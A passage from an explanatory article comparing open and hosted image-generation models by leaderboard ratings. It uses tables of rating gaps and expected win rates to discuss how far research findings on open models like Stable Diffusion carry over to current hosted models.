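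| April 2025 | GPT Image 1 (1,010) | Infinity 8B (874) | 136 | 69% |
| 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 (1,105) | FLUX.2 dev (1,000) | 105 | 65% |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (1,195) | Qwen-Image-2.1 (1,035) | 160 | 72% |

The list leaves out some models, including the versions of Midjourney that people used in 2022, so the early rows are the least reliable. Even so, the gap has not changed at a steady rate. It was large at the end of 2023, fell by about half when Playground AI released the open Playground v2.5 in February 2024, and halved again when Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 dev that August. Whether open models appear to be "catching up" or "falling behind" can depend entirely on the starting month.

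Published gaps also differ because ratings change over time. On Artificial Analysis, GPT Image 2 led Nvidia's open Cosmos3-Super by 109 points in June 2026 and by 178 in September. New votes, a change in the calculation or an unannounced change to the hosted model could each explain this. Arena's figure of roughly 200 covers only artistic prompts and comes from different voters, so it doesn't really contradict the figure of 160.

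People can now download an image model that voters rate about as highly overall as the best hosted model of 17 months earlier. Qwen-Image-2.1 rates slightly above GPT Image 1, which OpenAI put into its API in April 2025, shortly before GPT-4o's images won Alexander his bet.

### Applying studies of open models to hosted ones

That comparison makes the research look better than it is, because few studies of open models used the best one available. Many used Stable Diffusion 1.5 or a similar model.

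| Open model | Points behind GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | Expected wins for the hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 740 | 99% |
| SDXL | 518 | 95% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 354 | 88% |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 160 | 72% |

Results about what a model can't do are the least likely to carry over to other models. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 fails at a scene, that is hardly any evidence that a current hosted model would fail too. Leng and colleagues found that a generator can look safe because it garbles difficult prompts, so a study of a weak model may understate the harmful pictures a stronger one would produce with its filters off. Creţu and colleagues' warning about filtered training data is probably also more relevant to strong models, because they are better at combining ideas.

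A rating doesn't predict every kind of failure, however. Voters on Artificial Analysis put Janus-Pro at 532, below even DALL·E 2 and more than 200 points below the main versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Yet Janus-Pro handled Leng and colleagues' complicated prompts far better than the Stable Diffusion models they tested. Voters may prefer an attractive picture that leaves out part of the prompt to an ugly one that follows it.

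Open models also win at particular tasks. *GenAI Image Editing Showdown* (Willison, October 2025) describes Shaun Pedicini's comparison of seven editing models. Only Qwen-Image-Edit, which people can run themselves, removed all the brown sweets from a glass bowl, while OpenAI's and Google's models failed. This was one task out of 12, but a researcher interested in precise edits would have learned more from it than from the ratings.

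Outsiders can test directly whether a hosted model shares a fault by sending it the same prompts. At Arena's median price of about four cents an image for GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, 1,000 images cost around $40. This test can reveal stereotypes, garbled text or a missing bell, but not a fault that appears only after someone retrains the model.
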